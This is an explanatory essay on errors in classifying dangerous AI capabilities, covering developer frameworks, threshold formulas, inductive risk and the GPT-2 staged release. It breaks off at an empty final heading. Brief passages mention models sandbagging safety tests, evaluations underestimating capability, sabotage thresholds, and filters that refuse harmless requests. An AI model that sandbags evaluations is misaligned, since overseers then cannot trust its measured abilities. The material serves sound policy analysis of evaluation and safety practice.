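# False Negatives and False Positives in Classifying Dangerous AI Capabilities

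## Dangerous capability classification and its two errors

Dangerous capability classification sorts AI models into tiers by the serious harm they could help a person do or could do on their own. The companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier models, do most of this sorting themselves. They test a new model for a short list of abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or automating AI research. If the model reaches a set level in any of these, they add safeguards before releasing it and, at the highest tiers, before developing it further. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first policies of this kind in late 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers.

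A developer makes a designation when it decides to treat a model as having reached a dangerous tier. The developer can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is failing to designate a model that has reached the tier. An over-designation, or false positive, is designating a model that has not reached it. The developer has to decide before anyone knows what people will do with the model, so some errors of both kinds are probably unavoidable.

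### From threat model to safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a convenient case to follow through, because OpenAI wrote the steps down one by one.

A developer starts with a threat model, which describes who could use an AI system to cause what harm, and how. OpenAI counts only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a capability only if there is a plausible causal path to severe harm, the capability can be measured, a scenario is bad enough to meet the definition, the outcome was out of reach with older tools (those of 2021, for example), and the damage would be immediate or beyond remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet all five conditions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* excludes persuasion and leaves it to the company's usage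 rules and misuse investigations. Such exclusions can lead to a false negative before anyone runs a test, because a developer cannot designate a model as dangerous for a capability it does not track.

For each area it tracks, OpenAI sets capability thresholds above which it requires stronger safeguards. A model meets the lower biological threshold if it gives "novice" actors (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. This difference is called uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task over what other tools allow.

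Developers can't measure such a threshold directly, because that would mean giving novices the model and seeing whether they build a weapon, so they test for proxies. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed the threshold. Its biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea and the acquisition of materials to release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. If the automated results are unclear, OpenAI can order "deep dives": attempts by human experts to elicit dangerous help, laboratory studies, or assessments by outside evaluators.

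The scores go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, which weighs them with other evidence, including how sound the tests were. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. It also reviews a separate report on the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on the company's legal duties, lists further sources for risk assessment, including outside research and monitoring after release.

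A developer can also start applying safeguards while a model's classification is still undecided. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the top cyber tier for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this was a preliminary assessment and not a designation, but OpenAI had already paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI made the designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, after more tests.

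### The main schemes and their tiers

OpenAI has two tiers. High covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers abilities that open a new route with no ready precedent. Anthropic once organised its whole policy around numbered AI Safety Levels. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead lists capability thresholds and the measures Anthropic plans for each. The old numbering remains in ASL-3, the set of security and misuse safeguards that Anthropic first applied to a released model in May 2025. Anthropic labels its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

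| Scheme and tier | Ability that defines it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Tightens security; adds misuse safeguards before external release |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
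| OpenAI, High, self-improvement | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Tightens security |
| OpenAI, Critical, all areas | For example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help | Halts further development until it has specified safeguards that match the tier |
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using weapons of catastrophic potential | Maintains or improves ASL-3 protections |
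| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | Replacing the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extends protections at least that strong to more kinds of use; takes specific threat pathways to policymakers |
| Anthropic, sabotage in high-stakes settings | Enough access, autonomy and subterfuge to make sabotage with catastrophic consequences plausible | Reports on capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk |
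| Anthropic, automated research | Replacing all its research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Pursues ambitious security projects; logs all critical development work; submits its risk reports to outside review |

Some of these promises are firmer than others. Anthropic separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its scheme. No replacement seems to have appeared by early October, so version 2, from April 2025, remains the published text.

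Google DeepMind tests for Critical Capability Levels throughout a model's life and prepares mitigation plans for when a model reaches one, according to its *Frontier safety* page. It applies some safeguards earlier, as Google DeepMind (2025) explained when it introduced version 3.0 of its framework. The current version, 3.1 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), adds Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement with little external accountability. Much the same criticism applies to OpenAI, whose leadership makes the final decisions about its own models.

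### Four possible outcomes

Set the developer's decision against the truth about the model and there are four combinations.

| | Model is really above the threshold | Model is really below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer designates it** | Correct designation: the safeguards meet a real danger | Over-designation: the safeguards meet a danger that is not there |
| **Developer does not designate it** | Miss: the danger goes out without the safeguards meant for it | Correct clearance: the model goes out under ordinary rules |

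Suppose a company spends a week testing whether a model can break into well-defended networks. The model fails, so the company releases it without special cyber safeguards. Three months later, outsiders connect the same model to better tools and it completes the break-ins without human help, which makes the company's classification a miss. Now suppose a model beats trained virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, and its developer designates it a biological danger. A later trial finds that novices with the model do no better at lab work than novices with a search engine. The developer over-designated the model, and in the meantime its filters have been blocking biology students.

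OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of flagged models that really are dangerous, and it falls with every over-designation. Recall is the share of dangerous models that the tests flag, and it falls with every miss. A developer knows whether it has designated a model (the row of the table) but not whether the model is dangerous (the column), and it often never finds out. If a designated model is never used in an attack, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may not have been dangerous.

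### Why tests err in both directions

Tests tend to understate ability because elicitation, or drawing out the best a model can do, is hard. An evaluator with a few days of access and simple prompts may see much less than a determined user finds in six months. OpenAI tries to correct for this by testing at the highest settings, with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Even then, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on the abilities that may emerge in real use. A model might also sandbag, or perform worse in a safety test than in real conditions.

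The lower bound is in tension with another of OpenAI's rules. If a model scores below the preset thresholds on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is below High and recommend no further action. Frequent releases make a shortcut like this attractive, but it can easily produce a false negative. An error can also carry over from one model to the next, because OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra measures for models that it distils or fine-tunes from one it has already cleared, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in ability.

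Tests can also overstate danger, mostly because a written test doesn't measure laboratory skill. A model may correctly explain why a cell culture died to someone who still lacks the skill, equipment and patience to grow one. A high score also shows little about uplift if an online search would have turned up the same answers, so the choice of comparison group matters a great deal. OpenAI compares novices using a model with novices using the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Comparing the same model with everything freely available today could show much less uplift and lead to a different classification. OpenAI also tests a version that almost never refuses, which is deliberately more helpful to an attacker than the product most users get.

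### Errors about models and errors about requests

People who complain that a chatbot refused a harmless question and people who argue that a company has exaggerated a model's danger are often talking about different errors. The company makes its designation once, for the whole model. A safety classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous, decides separately on each exchange. It can wrongly block a harmless request whether or not the company's designation was right.

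A model designated ASL-3 also comes under filters, because ASL-3 protections include what Anthropic calls classifier guards. No filter can perfectly separate a vaccine researcher's question from a poisoner's, since the words may be identical. Developers can respond with a safety margin, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Some send blocked requests to a less capable model, a practice known as fallback. Anthropic also provides for trusted access, which gives vetted users exemptions from the filters.

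Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a day, 100 of them from people who want a weapon, and a filter catches 95 of those while wrongly blocking one harmless question in a thousand. The filter then blocks about 1,000 harmless questions a day, roughly ten for every dangerous one. If the model really can help build a weapon, those wrongful refusals are a side effect of stopping the 95. If the developer has wrongly classified the model as dangerous, the refusals prevent almost no harm, because even the 95 blocked answers would have given little real help. If the developer has missed a dangerous capability, there is no filter, so no harmless questions are refused and all 100 dangerous ones are answered.

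### What each error can cost

A false negative can lead to deaths if someone uses the model to make a weapon, or to the loss of money, data and essential services if someone uses it to break into computer systems. Some of the damage is permanent. Nobody can recall a model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained model) once a developer has published them or a thief has copied them. A company that cleared a model shortly before it caused serious harm would also lose trust, and its competitors probably would too.

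A miss by one company could also give another a reason to relax its safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

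The harms of over-designation are more ordinary and start immediately. Refusals block work by researchers, security engineers and students, and some customers switch to a competitor with looser filters. Releases are also delayed. In August 2026, before OpenAI had designated Astra, The Free Press Journal reported that a significant number of Astra-related and cyber-related research workloads were on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. Safeguards also use computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. These examples don't show that OpenAI was wrong about Astra, but a developer that wrongly designated a model would face the same kinds of delays and overhead.

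Delay can also reduce safety. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. This argument serves Anthropic's interest in continuing to build AI, but that does not make it false.

Repeated over-designation makes danger ratings less useful. If developers give most new models the same danger rating, customers and officials can no longer use it to identify which ones need special care (tier inflation). People who have heard several false warnings may also respond more weakly to a true one (alarm fatigue).

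## How the costs of each error set the evidence required

A developer that requires near-proof before it designates a model as dangerous will seldom over-designate, but it will miss more of the models that are dangerous. A developer that designates on slight suspicion has the opposite problem. How much evidence to require depends on how bad each error is, and decision theory has a short formula for calculating it.

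### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability, given everything the developer knows, that a model is above a capability threshold. M is the cost of a miss and F is the cost of an over-designation. Each measures how much worse the error is than the right decision about the same model. M is smaller than the total damage from an attack, because safeguards would have cost something and would not have prevented all of the damage.

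If the developer designates the model, it makes an error only if the model is below the threshold. The chance of that is 1 − p, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × F. If the developer does not designate the model, the expected cost is p × M. Designation is the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The minimum probability for declaring the capability present is the cost of an over-designation divided by the combined cost of an over-designation and a miss. If a miss costs 99 and an over-designation costs 1, that minimum is 1/100, or 1%. Suppose a developer has 100 models, each with a 3% chance of being dangerous. Designating them all would over-designate about 97, at a total cost of about 97, while designating none would miss about three, at a cost of about 297. Designating all of them is the better policy even though nearly every designation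 is wrong. However, so many false alarms can have further costs, which would raise the cost of an over-designation and therefore the minimum probability.

The probability above which the developer should designate a capability as dangerous depends only on how bad a miss is relative to an over-designation. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if a miss is nine times as bad, and to 0.1% if a miss is 999 times as bad. It rises to 80% if an over-designation is four times as bad as a miss.

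The formula also determines how confident a developer must be before declaring a capability absent. With a 1% bar, the developer must be more than 99% confident that the model is below the threshold. Finding no evidence of danger is enough only if the developer searched so thoroughly that it would very probably have found evidence if the model were dangerous.

Doctors have a version of this formula for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula with B in place of M and H in place of F. The paper reports that few doctors use it, partly because its thresholds often look implausible compared with what doctors actually do. Doctors may be deciding badly,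 or the calculations may leave out things that doctors and patients care about.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting. Doctors define some diseases by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot, so the chance of that event can be counted in both the probability of disease and the harm of leaving it untreated. An AI evaluator could make a similar mistake with the chance of an attack. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model can help build a weapon, a 1% chance that someone would then use it to cause a catastrophe, and a loss of 100,000 if they did. The expected loss is 5% × 1% × 100,000, or 50. An analyst who counts the 1% in both the probability that the model is dangerous and the loss from leaving it unguarded will get 0.5, and may leave it unguarded as a result.

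Some developers seem to have made the opposite mistake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observed that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely the harm was. That makes M too large and the thresholds too strict.

### Prior belief and the strength of a test

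The probability p combines what the developer believed before a test with what the test added. Odds make the two easier to separate. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. After a test, the developer multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result would be if the model had the capability, divided by how probable it would be if the model lacked it. If p₀ is the probability before the test, the developer should designate when

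likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (1 − p₀) / p₀

With M = 99 and F = 1, this works out as follows.

| Probability before the test | Designate if the likelihood ratio is above | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | Only on a result ten times likelier from a dangerous model |
| 1% | 1 | On any evidence in favour |
| 10% | 1/11 | Unless the evidence is at least 11 to 1 against |
| 50% | 1/99 | Unless the evidence is at least 99 to 1 against |

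Two evaluators can therefore agree about a test result and the costs and still disagree about designation. One might start with a prior probability of 0.1% because the model is small and similar models failed every test. Another might start at 10% because the previous model nearly reached the threshold, and would designate the new one without any positive evidence.

One clean test result is often not enough to clear a model. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A clean result is then one-ninth as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, a likelihood ratio of 1/9. If the developer initially put the probability that the model is dangerous at 10%, a clean result lowers it to about 1.2%, still above the 1% threshold for clearing it. A second clean result would lower it to about 0.14% if the two tests were independent, but they usually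 aren't, because tests that rely on the same prompts and tools tend to miss the same abilities.

Real tests may also be much weaker than this. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a model's failure on a task proves very little about what it can do. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw, in a benchmark. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. GPT-4 Turbo is old, but evaluators can underestimate newer models in the same way. If a test flags only 40% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones, a clean result lowers a 10% probability that a model is dangerous to only 6.6%.

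Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Assessing misuse requires less, because a developer only needs to know what attackers could get the model to do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could find this out if they were better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, but don't think current evaluations are good enough.

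### Testing further, or taking a cheaper measure

So far the developer has had two options. Doctors usually have a third, which is to order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out when doctors should do so, based on the probability that the patient has the disease. Below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing. Above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

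The same calculation works for a developer. Keep M = 99 and F = 1, and suppose that the better of the two tests above, which flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, costs 0.1 in money and delay. The expected cost of testing and then following the result is 0.1 + 9.9p + 0.1(1 − p). Clearing the model at once has an expected cost of 99p, and designating it at once has an expected cost of 1 − p. Testing has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 0.22% and 7.4%. At 10% the test isn't worth running, because even a clean result would leave the probability above the bar.

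With the weaker test, which flags only 40% of dangerous models, the range shrinks to between about 0.38% and 1.4%. Better elicitation mostly raises the upper end of the range, which lets a developer clear models it would otherwise have to designate. Developers who complain about over-designation therefore have a good reason to pay for better tests.

The University of California, Berkeley report *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests a rule of this kind for uplift studies. A developer can check whether the average measured uplift is below the threshold or, more cautiously, whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the developer should run a larger study. This is sensible, but the usual 95% interval is only a convention. A developer for whom a miss is 99 times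 as harmful as an over-designation should want a wider interval than one for whom the two are equally harmful.

A developer in the middle range can also take a cheap precaution. Suppose a dangerous model without safeguards would cause an expected loss of 1,000. Light safeguards, such as extra monitoring and fast account bans, cost 1 and avert 60% of the loss. Heavy safeguards, such as broad filters and strict identity checks, cost 20 and avert 95%. The developer pays for the safeguards whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. The expected costs are then:

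- no safeguards: 1,000p
- light safeguards: 1 + 400p
- heavy safeguards: 20 + 50p

If only heavy safeguards are available, they are worth using when 20 + 50p is less than 1,000p, which is true when p is above 20/950, or about 2.1%. The first formula gives the same threshold: F is 20 and M is 1,000 − 50 − 20 = 930, so F / (F + M) = 20/950.

If light safeguards are also available, they are worth using when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1/600, or 0.17%. The heavy safeguards must then be better than the light ones, rather than better than nothing. Compared with the light ones, they add a loss of 19 but avert a further 350 if the model is dangerous, so the developer should switch to them only when the probability is above 19/350, or 5.4%.

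| Probability that the model is dangerous | No safeguards | Light | Heavy | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 20.1 | None |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 20.5 | Light |
| 3% | 30 | 13 | 21.5 | Light |
| 10% | 100 | 41 | 25 | Heavy |

When light safeguards are available, a developer needs less evidence to act but more evidence to justify heavy safeguards. If the probability that a model has a dangerous capability is 3%, a developer with only heavy safeguards should use them, while a developer with both kinds should use the light ones. A policy that attaches one fixed package of safeguards to each threshold removes this choice. In August 2026, OpenAI paused research work before it had classified Astra, but such a pause is not a light measure.

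The result depends on how well the light safeguards work. If they avert just 10% of the loss, they are worth using only above 1%, and the developer should move to heavy safeguards at 2.2%. A developer that overrates its monitoring will therefore wait too long before doing more. The example also assumes that the developer decides only once. Waiting for more evidence has some value if the developer can still add safeguards later, but much less if it cannot.

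Regulators in other industries also use two thresholds, but they lean further towards caution. Koessler and colleagues describe the British nuclear industry, in which a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. In the calculation above, safeguards are added only until cost and benefit are equal. If "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, light safeguards would start at 0.017% and heavy ones at 0.54%. The legal term does not have to mean ten times, and critics of the principle complain that it is vague and can hold back innovation.

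### The dispute over inductive risk

Someone has to choose M and F. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should make that choice when they decide what the evidence shows. They call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk."

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments, because part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. No hypothesis is ever completely proven, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends "on how serious a mistake would be". A scientist should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic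 bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

In *Inductive risk and values in science*, Douglas (2000) extended the argument to the work that precedes the final verdict. Using studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, she argued that the consequences of error should also affect how scientists choose methods, describe data and interpret results. For example, a pathologist may have to decide whether a borderline tissue sample counts as a tumour. The decision affects how dangerous the chemical looks, and she has to make it before anyone can calculate a probability.

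In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children. A scientist who accepts that the batch is safe therefore can't serve both the vet and the doctor, and using the strictest standard for everyone would be too strict for the monkeys.

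Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct, and so must still make a value judgement. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks list laws without attaching probabilities to them.

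Following Jeffrey, an AI evaluator would report something like "a 4% chance that this model gives novices significant help with a known biological weapon". The developer could then decide whether to offer the model in its own service, a government whether to buy it, and another company whether to publish the weights of a similar model. A 4% chance might be acceptable for one of these decisions and not for another. If the evaluator reports only that the model "does not reach the threshold", they don't learn the probability and have to rely on the evaluator's judgment of what is acceptable.

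Rudner's and Douglas's arguments imply that the evaluator would have to say which errors the test was designed to avoid. Suppose graders review 40 attempts at a laboratory protocol. Ten are clearly correct, and eight are borderline, each containing one mistake that an expert would probably notice. The success rate is 25% if the graders fail the borderline answers and 45% if they pass them. If the developer has set its cutoff at 40%, the model reaches it only if the borderline answers pass. The evaluator makes similar choices about how long to spend on elicitation and what tools to give the comparison group.

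Jeffrey seems right about the final decision, because a designation is a decision to act, and the people who answer for its consequences should decide how much weight each error gets. But Douglas seems right about the testing, since any test an evaluator designs will favour one error over the other to some extent. Evaluators can accommodate much of both views by publishing a probability along with the result under each reasonable grading rule.

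Accounting for the costs of error in only one place also helps keep caution from accumulating unnoticed. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds conservatively, for example at halfway to expert ability for models whose weights the developer intends to publish. A cautious evaluator might then report the top of the confidence interval, and a cautious board might designate a model at a probability of 1%. Each step is defensible, but together they may be far stricter than anyone intended. If the evaluator's best estimate is 2% and the board's bar is 5%, the board should clear the model. But if the evaluator reports 10% to be safe, the board will designate it and believe the evidence required this.

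### When the possible loss has no clear limit

The most common objection to this kind of reasoning is that anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe can use it to demand any restriction on any evidence. As M grows, F / (F + M) approaches zero. If a miss does a million times as much harm as an over-designation, the threshold is about one in a million, and no existing test could show that a model is that unlikely to be dangerous. Lighter safeguards don't solve the problem. If the loss in the earlier example were a million instead of 1,000, the developer should use even the heavy safeguards whenever the probability of danger is above 0.0054%.

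Jeffrey noticed the same pattern in Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. He calculated that if a prize is worth 1,000 times the effort, it is rational to try even with only about a one in a thousand chance of success. He also discussed minimax, a rule that ignores probabilities and picks the option with the least bad worst case. In the safeguards example, the worst-case loss is 1,000 with no safeguards, 401 with light ones and 70 with heavy ones, so minimax always selects the heavy ones. Jeffrey thought this was too cautious as a general rule because it treats every decision as if an enemy chose the outcome. Some of this pessimism is appropriate for misuse, since attackers do look for the most damaging use of a model, but they don't decide whether the model has the ability.

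M is the expected loss that designation would prevent, not the worst outcome anyone can imagine. A model that could help someone build a weapon causes no deaths unless a person wants to use it that way, gets the materials, avoids the police and succeeds. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000,000 and the chance of all this happening is 0.1%, the expected loss is 1,000. This reasoning limits M, but it depends on another probability that nobody has measured. It also works badly for pandemics and other disasters in which a small chance of an extreme outcome may account for most of the expected loss.

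Over-designation could also lead to deaths, for example if filters slow down vaccine research or stop defenders from finding a flaw before attackers do. If M is a million and F is 10,000, the bar is back at about 1%. Anyone who cites a remote catastrophe to argue for a restriction also has to consider the remote catastrophes that the restriction might cause. These are hard to estimate, hard to compare with the harm from misuse, and easy for a developer to exaggerate. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit justifies one expected death, using company revenue to measure benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure of what AI contributes to basic science.

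Nobody knows p, but a developer often only needs to know which side of the bar it is on. In the example with two kinds of safeguards, light safeguards are the best choice when p is anywhere from 0.17% to 5.4%, so two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of thirty could agree on what to do. If the plausible range crosses a bar, the developer has a reason to test further. The harder problem is that the experts may all be wrong in the same direction. They seldom learn the truth about a model, so they have few chances to correct their estimates.

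Koessler and colleagues propose that companies, and ideally regulators, state in advance the maximum acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. They would then work out which model capabilities would push the risk above that limit, and set capability thresholds there. Such limits can be very strict about large disasters while still allowing some risk. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. A hundredfold increase in deaths therefore lowers the permitted probability ten-thousandfold.

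Other industries don't share a single risk threshold that AI regulators could copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable probabilities that range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. A risk threshold can also be impossible to test. Suppose a regulator allows a model to raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by 1 in 10,000, and two capable groups try every year. To stay within that limit, the model must raise each group's chance of success by no more than 0.005 percentage points. A study with a few hundred novices couldn't detect a difference that small, so evaluators would still have to rely on written tests and expert judgement.

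For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. They also point out that a company facing a fixed limit has a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easy to do. Separate assessors could each estimate one stage of an attack, so that none of them controls the final figure. Regulators could also check the estimates or make their own. The company also should not choose M and F alone, because most of the people a miss would harm are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

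## GPT-2 and persuasion

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld a language model called GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. The company had no capability thresholds then, and nobody had agreed on how much evidence such a decision needed. Critics still use the episode as an example of an AI company exaggerating a danger. Developers still disagree about whether persuasion counts as a dangerous capability.

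### What OpenAI feared and what it knew

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the misuses it was worried about: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released a much smaller model.

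Beyond the text GPT-2 produced, OpenAI had little evidence that the model was dangerous. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 wrote reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, but it could do poorly on technical ones. It sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on Amazon reviews so that it could write reviews with a chosen star rating. But the company reported no test of whether readers believed the text, or whether a propagandist would find the model cheaper than paying writers.

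OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and accepted that other researchers could build the same model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. Popular accounts, in which OpenAI declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release, leave all this out.

### Nine months of staged release

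In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions of the model one at a time.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's assessment at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Much less capable than the full model |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the smallest version, but many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Readers find the text convincing; more than five groups have replicated GPT-2 |
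| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

Outside researchers later ran some of the tests that had been missing in February. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell University study judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In a later Cornell survey, readers gave the three larger versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. That is a fair argument about one release, but a developer that compares each model only with the previous one could approve many small increases that add up to a large one.

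Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. This showed that extremists could misuse the model, but by November OpenAI had found no case of anyone doing so. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. Only the smaller versions had been public until then, so the lack of known misuse was weaker evidence about the largest one.

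The delay also gave researchers time to work on detection, but the results were disappointing. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, while the company thought a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Consider a website that receives a million posts a day, 1% of them machine-written. A detector that is 95% accurate on both kinds of post will catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 posts by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it will wrongly flag 990.

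### Criticism and defence

Many academic researchers reacted badly to the announcement. The next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported two of their complaints, that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to generate media hype. Withholding the model also stopped most researchers from checking OpenAI's claims. From May, OpenAI shared the larger versions with selected partners, but partners who depend on a company for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access.

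Others thought OpenAI was right to delay. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The delay also let OpenAI practice for more dangerous models while giving up little. OpenAI finished the staged release even after other groups had released larger models, because it wanted to give future developers a complete test case. According to MIT Technology Review, the company judged both staged release and research partnerships worth repeating.

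Rehearsing staged release with GPT-2 didn't guarantee that it would work for other models. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.

### Was it an over-designation?

OpenAI had no capability tier for GPT-2 to reach, so whether the model was a false positive depends on what OpenAI was claiming. The Cornell results suggest it was right if it meant that GPT-2 could write deceptive text that many readers would believe. But nothing it had seen by November supports the claim that releasing the model would cause serious harm. People who call the episode a false alarm usually mean the claim about harm.

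The lack of harm doesn't settle the question, because the delay may have prevented some misuse. Nobody seems to have traced a large deception campaign to GPT-2 since OpenAI released the full model, which makes it less likely that the delay prevented one. This is weak evidence, because better text generators soon replaced GPT-2 and such campaigns are hard to trace.

OpenAI could also have been right to wait even if serious harm was improbable. Suppose the delay did 1 unit of harm and misuse, if the danger was real, would have done 20. If waiting would have prevented all of the misuse, it was worthwhile as long as the probability of real danger was above 5%. The strongest objection to OpenAI's decision is probably that one company's delay couldn't achieve much. Several groups had replicated GPT-2 within six months, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. If waiting would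 have prevented only a tenth of the misuse, the probability of real danger would have had to be above 50% to justify it.

### Did OpenAI cry wolf?

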